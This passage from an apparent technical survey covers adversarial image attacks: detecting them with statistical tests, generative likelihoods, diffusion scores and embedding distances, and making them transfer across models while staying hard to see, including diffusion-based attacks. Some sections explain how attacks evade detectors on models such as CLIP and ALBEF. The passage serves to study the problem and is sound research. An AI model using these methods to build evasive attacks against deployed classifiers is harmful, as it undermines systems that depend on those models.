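Attackers can also mix their images with natural ones. Zhou and colleagues estimate that when the share of attacked images is halved, the test needs about four times as much data for the same power. With a budget of 8/255 and 10% of the images attacked, the combined test detected 65% of batches of 50 images and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 2% attacked, it never detected more than 11% of batches, even with 1,000 images in each. The set of natural images used for comparison stayed at 100, which limited the benefit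 of larger batches.

When attacks are rare, a detector that judges images one at a time can flag more natural images than adversarial ones. If 10 of 1,000 images are attacks and the detector wrongly flags 5% of natural images, it will flag about 50 natural images and at most 10 attacks.

Natural images can also fail a test for equal distributions. Zhou and colleagues tried their two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unaltered images similar to CIFAR-10. The tests flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of its batches, with thresholds set to flag only 5% of batches from the original distribution. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches failed, the tests still detected more than 99% of PGD batches with a budget of 4/255. The raised thresholds give a better test of whether images are "close to natural" because they allow the kind of variation that occurs between two natural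 datasets, whereas a good test of exact equality will reject almost any difference if given enough images.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Another approach is to train a model of natural images and ask how probable it finds a new one. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image:

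p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

They turned this into a test for a single image by ranking its likelihood among those of the training images. If T of N training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 8/255 consistently lowered the images' likelihood, though the changes were barely visible. Song, Nowozin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples mainly lie in regions of low probability, where classifiers have had little training. This supports the earlier suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues.

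Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations also lowered the likelihood, but it reduced a ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while a one-step gradient attack reduced it to 15%. Low likelihood therefore can't fully explain the errors. PixelCNN was much better at detecting changes that lowered the likelihood than changes that raised it.

Likelihood tests have a serious limitation, because a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to new images of the same kind. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, then tested it on house numbers from SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the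 house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under Glow as a typical CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNN also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers, so a test that rejects only low likelihoods would accept them as natural CIFAR-10 images.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens especially when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. The pixels of a plain surface are easier to predict than those of leaves or fur. This may also explain why likelihood did well in PixelDefend's experiments, since adding a faint pattern or noise to a photograph makes its pixels harder to predict.

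Even a perfect model wouldn't remove the problem, because the most probable image can look unnatural, as Theis's string of 1s did. Suppose natural images consisted of 3,072 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. The image with every value at zero would have the highest density, about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image, but images near it would almost never occur. There are far more possible images at a typical distance from zero, and together they hold nearly all the probability. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports a similar pattern in real image models, where blurry, unnatural pictures occupy the regions of highest density.

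Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, tested whether a model's likelihood for an input was close to its likelihood for natural data, rather than whether it was high. This test detected out-of-distribution images in several difficult cases, but an adversarial image with an ordinary likelihood would still pass it.

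Density also depends on how the images are represented, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) emphasises. For example, a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a density of 1 everywhere. Its square contains the same information but has a density of 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1. Total variation and KL divergence don't change under reversible transformations like this, so they are better measures of how far an attack has moved the distribution, although they are harder to estimate.

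Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, provide other signals, including the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) found that attacked images usually had longer scores than natural ones, except when the attack took the score model into account. An unusually short score can also be a warning sign. In the normal-distribution example above, the score's length would be zero for the all-zero image and about 55 for a typical one.

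Another signal is how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. *DiffDefense* (2023) used the reconstruction error to detect five attacks, with an AUC between 0.99 and 1. AUC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passed images through a diffusion model in both directions and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. The classifier easily separated attacked images from natural ones, but it learned from examples of attacks, so it may not recognise new kinds. Neither result shows that the attacked images look unnatural. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a useful control, since noise lowered the likelihood of images in PixelDefend's experiments without fooling the classifier much.

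### Distances inside vision-language models

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks on models that process both images and text. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers argue that natural images' embeddings lie near a manifold and that an attack pushes an image's embedding off it, which increases that embedding's average distance from randomly chosen natural ones.

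Their theorem assumes that natural embeddings lie within some distance α of the manifold and that adversarial ones lie more than 3α away. That condition isn't enough by itself, because a point off the manifold can still be closer on average to the natural points than one of the natural points is. For example, if natural points lie evenly along a line 10 units long, a point 1 unit above the middle is about 2.8 units from them on average, while a natural point at the end of the line averages 5. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

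GeoDetect compares an image's embedding with those of natural images using four scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the 10 closest natural embeddings. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the natural mean, allowing for how much natural embeddings vary in each direction. The kernel density score estimates how crowded the region around the embedding is. The table gives the AUC, as a percentage, for ImageNet photographs attacked with a budget of 8/255. CLIP keeps image and text embeddings separate, while ALBEF also fuses them into a joint representation.

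| Score | CLIP, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7 | 98.6 | 51.9 |
| LID | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 99.9 | 81.4 |
| Kernel density | 98.7 | 96.8 | 66.8 |

Detection was nearly perfect in several cases where the attack targeted the image embedding, which the detector examines. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused representation, the nearest-neighbour score did little better than chance. On TCL, another model that fuses images and text, the score's AUC for the same kind of attack was 33% to 34% on two collections of captioned photographs. In those tests, attacked images tended to be closer to their natural neighbours than unaltered images were, the opposite of what the geometric argument implies.

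Attacks that took the detector into account also weakened it. On the captioned dataset Flickr30k, the nearest-neighbour AUC fell from 99.99% to 67.8% for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and from 99.8% to 51.4% for ALBEF. LID was often more robust, with an AUC of 93.1% for the same CLIP model on the captioned dataset COCO. But for CLIP with a transformer image encoder, the LID AUC fell from 99.4% to 31.6% on Flickr30k. These results show robustness to such attacks only for some combinations of score, model and dataset, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust to them.

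## Experiments with bounded pixel changes: success, transfer and visibility

Bounded attacks allow a fairly clean test of the trade-off, because an experimenter can tighten the limit on pixel changes, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the success rate falls. The drop is small when the attacker has full access to the model, but it is harder to measure when the attack has to transfer to another model.

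### The cost of a cap on each pixel

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied white-box attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes to an image. Their ImageNet budget was 20, with each value in the image ranging from 0 to 1. An attacker could therefore change 20 values by the full range, or all 150,528 values by about 0.00013 each. Because L1 attacks tend to concentrate on a few pixels, the researchers also capped the change to any single value, tightening the cap in stages from 64/255 to 2/255.

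Without a cap on the change to each pixel, APGD-L1, a version of PGD for L1 budgets, fooled ResNet-50 on 89.43% of 766 photographs. A cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate by about four points, to 85.51%, and cut the median LPIPS distance by about two thirds, from 0.0155 to 0.0049. Tightening the cap to 2/255 lowered the success rate by almost seven more points and reduced LPIPS only slightly further.

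The capped attack's lower LPIPS didn't come only from a smaller total change to the image. Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the same total change as the capped attack. The largest change to any value was typically 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The effective number of changed values, calculated as (Σ|δ|)²/Σδ², where δ is the change to each value, rose from 215 without the cap to 1,770 with it, or about 1% of the image.

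The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 succeeded 92% of the time with a cap of 16/255 throughout the search, but only 47% of the time when the researchers ran it without a cap and trimmed the largest changes afterwards. Trimming removes part of the attack, whereas a search under the cap can change other pixels instead.

An attack can reach a lower LPIPS without the four-point loss in success seen with APGD-L1. FMN-L1, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded on 90.08% of the same ImageNet photographs without any cap, with a median LPIPS of 0.0041. It beat the capped APGD-L1 on both measures. Adding a cap of 8/255 to FMN-L1 lowered its median LPIPS to 0.0025 and its success rate to 88.64%, a drop in success small enough to be due to chance.

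In some settings, a cap raised the measured success rate. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every image allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed available attacks. More searching narrowed a similar gap on ResNet-50 from 4 percentage points to 2.

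Capping the pixel changes reduced attack success more on some adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained to resist L∞ changes, APGD-L1 could not keep 95% of its uncapped success under any cap the researchers tried. Such training teaches a network to ignore small changes spread across the image, so large isolated changes may be the main weakness left.

All these LPIPS values are low. PGD with the usual budget of 16/255 averaged 0.155 in Dai and colleagues' experiments, about ten times the median for uncapped APGD-L1, although the two studies used different photographs. An attacker with full access to a model can fool it most of the time with changes far smaller than the usual budget allows. Researchers find that they need the larger budget for transfer attacks.

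### Why transfer needs larger or better-aimed changes

An attack computed on a surrogate model loses strength against the target when the two models disagree on which way to move pixel values. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, every value matters equally to the target, and the two models agree on the direction for a share *p* of the values. Changes to those values raise the target's loss and the other changes lower it, so the net effect is 2*p* − 1 times what the attacker could have achieved with the target's own gradient.

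If *p* is 0.55, the attack keeps only a tenth of its effect. The attacker can make up for this with a change ten times as large, or look for directions on which models agree more often. Raising *p* from 0.55 to 0.60 doubles the effect without making the change larger.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both routes. All the attacks below used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The last column shows the average success rate on seven unseen models, including the two shown.

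| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 71.7% |

The one-step attack fooled the surrogate only half the time but transferred better than ten small steps, probably in part because it changes almost every pixel value by the full 16/255. The other attacks in the table improve transfer mainly by changing the pixels in better directions.

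**Momentum** adds up the gradients from successive rounds, so that a brief reversal doesn't change the direction of the step:

g_new = μ·g_old + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

Here ∇L is the current gradient of the loss, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four rounds. Ordinary PGD moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the value moves up all four times.

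This also explains why momentum can make an attack more visible within the same budget. With steps of 1.6/255, a value that moves up ten times reaches the limit of 16/255, while one that moves up eight times and down twice ends 9.6/255 from its starting point. The PSNR figures that Dai and colleagues report correspond to a typical change (root mean square) of about 9.5/255 for PGD and 11.5/255 for MI-FGSM.

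**Input transformation** computes the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as resized and padded, shifted, or darkened ones. A direction that helps only when every pixel is in exactly the right place tends to cancel out across the copies. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that several later methods of this kind had looked better than earlier ones because they used more copies. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, adding random noise to 20 copies succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for resizing and padding a single copy. When resizing and padding also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.5%.

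**Neighbourhood sampling** averages gradients from points around the current image. Variance tuning, one version of this, calculates

V(x) = (average gradient near x) − (gradient at x)

and adds V to the gradient at x, which leaves the average for the neighbourhood. The attacker then moves towards a broad region of high loss rather than a narrow peak. A different model's loss will have its peaks in slightly different places, so a broad region is more likely to cover them.

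Attackers can also change the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues tested several modified versions of ResNet-50, most of them designed to make its output vary more smoothly with the input. Adversarial images made with the original fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 79.6% of the time. Those made with one modified version succeeded 99.5% of the time, although that version classified only 34.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate surrogate.

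Averaging several adversarial examples of the same photograph, an idea known as adversarial example soups, can help with both transfer and invisibility. If every example is within ε of the photograph, so is their average. Averaging keeps the changes on which the examples agree and cancels opposing ones, so if one of two examples raises a pixel value by 16/255 and the other lowers it by 16/255, the pixel returns to its original value. The averaged image therefore differs from the photograph no more than the individual examples do on average, and usually less. It transfers well only if the changes the examples share also fool other models, which an experimenter has to test.

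### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the images by PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and a measure of colour difference. Almost all the attacks were more perceptible than PGD, and they concluded that stealthiness may conflict with transferability.

PGD was also one of the weakest attacks in the comparison. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-19 72.7% of the time, Inception-v3 43.6% and a transformer 21.2%. GAPF, which trains a network to produce the changes, reached 99.6%, 99.2% and 72.5% on the same models. Comparing attacks at a single budget therefore means comparing clean-looking images that often fail with rougher ones that usually work.

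Visibility also does not rise steadily with success at that budget. In the measurements by Dai and colleagues given earlier, LPIPS nearly doubles from PGD to MI-FGSM but is almost unchanged from MI-FGSM to OPS, the strongest attack they tested, even though the success rate more than doubles. Some of these attacks rank differently by FID, but FID may partly reflect their success.

### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

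Dai and colleagues argue that the conflict between transfer and imperceptibility is an artefact of giving every attack the same budget. They ran each attack with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted its success against eight image scores. With a curve for each attack, readers can compare two attacks at a success rate that both reach.

The order then largely reverses. At PGD's success rate of 32%, stronger attacks needed much smaller budgets and had better image scores. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255. MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over a neighbourhood and shrinks the step for pixel values whose gradients are large, needed 6/255. In terms of the earlier calculation, MDCSMEF finds directions on which the models agree more often, so a smaller change is enough.

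This is the more useful comparison for an attacker who can choose the budget. Someone who needs to succeed half the time has no reason to change pixels by up to 16/255 in every attack. A fixed budget still makes sense for testing a defence claimed to withstand every change up to that size.

The average success rates in this study include the surrogate as one of the eight models, which raises the averages of weak attacks most. If PGD fools the surrogate every time, its average of 31.98% implies a success rate of about 22% on the seven unseen models. The same correction lowers the OPS average only slightly, from 96.1% to 95.5%. Two attacks with equal averages can also differ in their success on the surrogate, and therefore on the unseen models, so matching attacks by average success doesn't exactly match their transfer.

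### Reshaping the change

Dai and colleagues also designed an addition to existing attacks, which they call ST, for "stealthy transfer". It keeps the attack's way of choosing directions and alters only how far each pixel value moves. Its starting point is that attacks push many values all the way to the limit, which produces coloured speckles and ringing along edges. ST therefore adds a penalty for the largest change:

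minimise −L(x + δ) + λ·‖δ‖∞

The change δ must still stay within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is awkward to handle directly because it depends only on whichever value has changed most. ST replaces it with an equivalent expression:

λ·‖δ‖∞ = the largest value of δ·z over all lists z whose absolute entries sum to at most λ

For example, if δ = (3, −1) and λ = 2, the best choice is z = (2, 0), which gives 6. That equals λ times the largest change, 2 × 3. The problem now has two sets of variables, the change δ (the primal variable) and a list of corrections *v* that plays the part of z (the dual variable). Each round updates both:

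1. The original attack proposes a direction *u*, for example from momentum.
2. ST moves the change by α(*u* − *v*), where α is the step size, and pulls any value that has gone too far back within the budget.
3. It updates the corrections by adding β(2δ_new − δ_old), so values that have moved far receive larger corrections.
4. It shrinks the corrections until their absolute values sum to at most λ. If the total is too large, this subtracts the same amount from every correction and sets the small ones to zero, so only the values that have moved most are held back.
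5. It can blend the new change and corrections with the old ones, although the default setting simply keeps the new ones.

Suppose the attack would otherwise raise a pixel value by a full step of 1.6/255. A correction of 0.5 reduces the rise to 0.8/255, and a correction of 2 turns it into a fall of 1.6/255.

The table compares four attacks with and without ST at a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Lower values are better for all three image scores.

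| Attack | Success, without → with ST | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% → 32.31% | 0.155 → 0.128 | 8.29 → 6.69 | 40.89 → 42.52 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% → 44.19% | 0.289 → 0.198 | 13.08 → 10.36 | 59.85 → 57.65 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.16% → 83.00% | 0.214 → 0.199 | 7.08 → 6.65 | 112.28 → 109.12 |
| OPS | 96.10% → 95.66% | 0.293 → 0.257 | 6.75 → 5.76 | 143.21 → 136.01 |

Across all seven attacks, ST lowered LPIPS by an average of 17% and left success about the same. The largest change usually still reached 16/255, but Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values reached this limit, which fits the higher PSNR. ST also did better than giving the original attack a smaller budget. For MI-FGSM, it improved the plotted image scores at every success rate the researchers compared.

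These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose λ separately for each attack to get the best image scores on the same 1,000 photographs used for the final results. Choosing λ on different photographs would remove that advantage.

They then compared ST with three attacks designed for stealthy transfer. CAME concentrates its changes in regions that several classifiers rely on, PS Attack uses a model of the smallest differences people notice, and TESSER smooths its changes. The surrogate this time was ViT-B/16. At a success rate of about 63%, the scores were:

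| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

OPS with ST has about a quarter of the LPIPS of the best specialised attack. Most of that difference probably comes from OPS, since ST improved LPIPS by only 7% on average with this surrogate. Starting with an attack that transfers well and reducing its budget was more effective here than designing one for stealth.

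### How much of the conflict is an artefact?

The comparison at equal success shows that an attack that transfers better need not be easier to notice than one that transfers worse, at least as measured by the image scores. An attacker who has already picked an attack still faces a trade-off, because each attack needed a larger change to succeed more often. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MDCSMEF succeeded about 50% of the time at 6/255 and 81% at 16/255. MI-FGSM gained only seven points between 16/255 and 22/255.

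The same is true of the best available attacks taken together. The Pareto frontier is the set of attack and budget combinations that no other combination beats on both success and imperceptibility. By definition, moving along it towards more success lowers imperceptibility. A new attack can push the frontier outwards, as OPS did, but an attacker still has to choose a point on the new frontier.

Nobody has shown how far the frontier can move. The minimum distances derived earlier from an attack's success rate apply to total variation and KL divergence, not to the size of the pixel changes. Theory therefore doesn't rule out a future attack that transfers almost every time with pixel changes of at most 2/255, though none of the experiments here comes close to that.

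"Imperceptible" in these experiments means a good score on an automatic measure, since Dai and colleagues used no human raters. Only human studies can show whether people would notice an improvement in LPIPS from 0.156 to 0.042.

### Does transfer depend on leaving the data distribution?

One attack can transfer more than another with a smaller change if it changes the image in a better direction. One explanation for why different networks share these directions is that classifiers learn similar things about natural images and fail in similar ways on other inputs.

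Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, turned this idea into an attack. They reasoned that pushing a picture of a dog away from the distribution of dog pictures should make it hard for any model to recognise. The most direct way would be to follow the gradient of log p(x|y), the log-density of images x with label y, downhill. Nobody knows that density, so they retrained the surrogate to make its own gradient resemble it. Their training objective adds a penalty for the mismatch:

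D = E‖∇ log p_θ(y|x) − ∇ log p(x|y)‖²

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label, and E is an average over natural images.

The second gradient is unknown, but the penalty can do without it. In one dimension, write s for the surrogate's gradient and p for the density. Expanding the square gives E[s²], a constant, and −2∫s·p′, because p times the gradient of log p is p′. Integration by parts turns −2∫s·p′ into 2∫s′·p, which is 2E[s′]. The penalty is therefore

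D = E[s²] + 2E[s′] + constant

and an average over training images is enough to estimate it. For whole images, a sum of second derivatives takes the place of s′, and Zhu and colleagues estimate it with one random vector per image.

At a budget of 16/255, images made by running PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 53.00% of the time, and images made with the retrained ResNet-50 fooled it 98.26% of the time. Against a transformer, retraining raised the success rate from 3.82% to 58.46%. A detector of unusual inputs also rated the images made with the retrained model as further from ordinary ImageNet photographs than those made with the ordinary one.

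The success rates are good evidence that the retraining works, but weaker evidence that it works by matching the data distribution. The term E[s²] penalises large gradients, which makes the surrogate smoother, and other researchers have improved transfer by smoothing surrogates without trying to match any data distribution. Retraining a surrogate with that term alone would help separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of matching the distribution. The detector isn't independent evidence either, because it calculates its score from a classifier's outputs, which the attack is designed to change.

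Leaving the distribution is not enough to fool a classifier, because the direction of the change matters too. In the PixelDefend experiments, random noise also made images less likely, but it caused far fewer errors than an attack of the same size.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), developed a mathematical version of the same idea. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold M and that images of different classes are well separated. With two classes, A and B, each classifier is a product of two functions:

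f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x)

The sign of f gives the label. The first factor, f_b, is positive for points closer to what the classifier has learned of A and negative for points closer to B. The second depends only on the distance d from the manifold:

φ = (r − d)/(r + d)

On the manifold, φ is 1, so f_b determines the label. At a distance greater than r, φ is negative and the label flips. If r is 0.02 and an attacker moves an image 0.03 away from the manifold, φ is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, and the classifier mislabels the image.

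Chen and Liu prove that if the surrogate and the target have the same φ, then for any natural image in the regions whose labels the surrogate has learned, every adversarial example made on the surrogate also fools the target. This holds even if the surrogate learned the wrong label for that image, because the flip depends only on φ. This is one possible reason why a surrogate with 34.9% accuracy could produce attacks that transfer 99.5% of the time.

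Chen and Liu also prove that every natural image has an off-manifold adversarial example if r is smaller than a constant that measures how much room the manifold leaves around itself. There is less room where the manifold curves sharply or folds back near itself, because moving away from one part of it brings an image closer to another. For example, no point between two parallel sheets 0.03 apart is more than 0.015 from the manifold, so if r is 0.02, no image between them is far enough away to flip. Chen and Liu suggest that places without enough room help to explain why transfer attacks often fail.

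The proof of transfer relies heavily on assuming that both models have the same φ. It doesn't explain why two networks would respond in the same way when an image leaves the manifold. The formula for φ also ignores direction, so random noise that moved an image further than r from the manifold would flip its label just as an attack does. In high dimensions, noise moves an image almost straight off the manifold, yet real classifiers mostly withstand it. When Chen and Liu replace their classifiers with neural networks that closely approximate them, they can prove only that an attack leaves the target with little confidence in the correct label, not that the label changes.

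The two accounts describe "leaving the distribution" differently. Zhu and colleagues lower the density of images with the correct label, while Chen and Liu increase the distance from all natural images. Bayes' rule connects them:

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

An attack can lower the left-hand side by making the image look less like its true class, which reduces p(y|x), or by making it less probable as a natural image, which reduces p(x). People must still see the original class in an adversarial example, so p(y|x) has to stay high and the drop must come mainly from p(x). If the retrained surrogate really steers images toward lower density, its successful adversarial examples are less natural than the original photographs, as Chen and Liu's model would also predict.

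Experiments with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, support this only for some attacks. The process should pull an off-manifold image back towards natural ones. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, PGD fooled the defended classifier 13.1% of the time, little more than the classifier's 8.3% error rate on unaltered images. But an attack that used an adversarially trained surrogate succeeded 69.4% of the time, and CDA, which trains a network to produce its changes, succeeded 62.0% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures of the defence to changes that carry visual meaning. Images with these changes may lie closer to the manifold than PGD's, or the changes may be too coarse for DiffPure to remove.

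An attacker could therefore also seek transfer by staying near the manifold and changing features that every classifier uses. The version of Zhu and colleagues' attack that aims for a chosen wrong label partly does this, because it pulls the image towards the distribution of the target class. When it started from a plain grey image with no limit on the change, it produced patterns with recognisable features of the target class. If the pull is strong enough, people will see the target class too, and the image will no longer be an adversarial example.

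Which strategy works may depend on the size of the budget. Chen and Liu assume that the attacker can't move far enough to reach natural images of another class, and under that assumption leaving the manifold is the main route to a transferable error. Larger changes allow other routes. Unaltered ImageNet-A photographs fool many models, and edits to weather or background often transfer too. Both kinds of image differ from a given source photograph by far more than 16/255.

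## Experiments with attacks built on image generators

A pixel budget limits the size of a change to an image but doesn't control how the change looks. Attacks built on image generators replace the budget with a model trained on photographs. If the attack's images all come from that model, even a heavily changed image may look like a photograph.

Attacks built on image generators can be expected to leave less noise than pixel attacks, for two reasons. First, a generator can't easily produce some kinds of change. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compressed codes used by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and uses its decoder to turn the altered code into pixels. The resulting changes are smooth and large-scale, with less of the fine speckle that pixel attacks leave. Second, if an attacker makes a change partway through a diffusion model's denoising, the remaining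 steps tend to remove whatever looks like noise.

Neither is a guarantee, because the search may find the generator's flawed images first, like the misshapen A in the earlier letter experiment.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

During training, a program mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise in x_t. The score of the noisy images (the gradient of their log-density) is then approximately −ε̂/√(1 − ᾱ_t), where ε̂ is the predicted noise.

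DDIM, a common sampling method, then works as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Predict the noise and estimate the clean image: x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂)/√ᾱ_t.
3. Mix this estimate with a smaller share of the predicted noise to get x_{t−1}.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

For a pixel value of 0.8, with ᾱ_t = 0.25 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.5 ≈ 0.833. If the network predicts the noise correctly, step 2 recovers 0.8. If ᾱ is 0.36 at the next step, the new value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88. In a real run, the early estimates are poor but improve as the noise shrinks.

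DDIM adds no new randomness, so it can also run backwards. Running it backwards, called DDIM inversion, turns a photograph into a noisy version from which the sampler can approximately rebuild the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which presents an attack called APA, notes that methods for editing a given image usually start from such an inversion, not from random noise.

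Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then decodes the result into pixels. It also follows a text prompt. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the sampler predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

### Four ways to steer the sampler

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which edits a given photograph. The method inverts the photograph for 5 of 20 steps, then adjusts the noisy latent over 30 rounds so that the finished image fools a surrogate model. Two further terms guide the search. One spreads the generator's attention to the class name evenly over the image, so that this attention no longer picks out the object. The other preserves the layout by keeping the generator's links between parts of the image close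 to the original ones.

ACA also edits photographs through Stable Diffusion's latents. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes it as PGD on those latents, constrained to a manifold. ACA's images can differ a lot from their sources. *SCA* (2024) reports an average LPIPS of 0.597 and an SSIM of 0.514 for them, and notes that small changes to a latent can greatly alter the finished image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which ACA added a second aircraft to the picture.

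AdvDiff makes a new image from noise. It steers the generator towards the true class and, during sampling, adds a classifier's gradient to push the image towards a wrong label.

NatADiff also starts from noise, but its prompt names both the true class and the wrong one. Song and colleagues describe the method as steering towards the region where the two classes meet. An image that fits such a prompt may contain both objects, which is the same problem as with the added hot-air balloons. During generation, NatADiff also returns to noisier stages and repeats some of the denoising.

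AdvDiff and NatADiff have no source photograph, so LPIPS and similar scores don't apply to them.

### What DiffAttack gains and gives up

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with other transfer attacks on 1,000 photographs. The table gives results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Accuracy is averaged over ten unseen models, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Accuracy of unseen models | FID |
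|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 57.8 |
| PerC-AL (limits the visible colour difference) | 86.8% | 58.2 |
| NCF (recolours the image) | 57.8% | 70.9 |
| MI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 49.8% | 81.2 |
| S²I-FGSM (pixel attack) | 40.9% | 79.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39.2% | 62.6 |

DiffAttack transferred slightly better than the best pixel attack here, and its FID was much closer to that of the unaltered photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, it transferred less well than a pixel attack called PI-FGSM, leaving 65.4% accuracy rather than 58.4%. Each attack ran at only one strength, so the table can't show which would have the better FID at equal success.

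The trade-off depends largely on how far the attacker inverts the photograph. The early denoising steps settle the layout and the later ones add detail, so a deeper inversion gives the attack more room to alter the image but risks changing its content. FID was 97.9 with 10 inverted steps and 66.7 with 5, and the safeguards for layout and reconstruction lowered it further, to 62.3.

Adding the attention term lowered the accuracy of unseen models only from 66.5% to 65.4%, a small effect given the term's prominence in the paper.

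Chen, Chen and colleagues also argue that DiffAttack resists defences that purify images, because its own images have already been through denoising. DiffPure raised Inception-v3's accuracy against DiffAttack by only 13.9 percentage points, less than against any other attack they tested. But PI-FGSM, a pixel attack, was stronger by final accuracy. Purification raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 21.5% against PI-FGSM, and from 13.9% to 27.8% against DiffAttack.

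### Adversarial examples as a product of two densities

DiffAttack balances its aims by adding up weighted penalties. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, express the same balance in terms of probability. In their method, AdvPP, adversarial examples are random draws from a density

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

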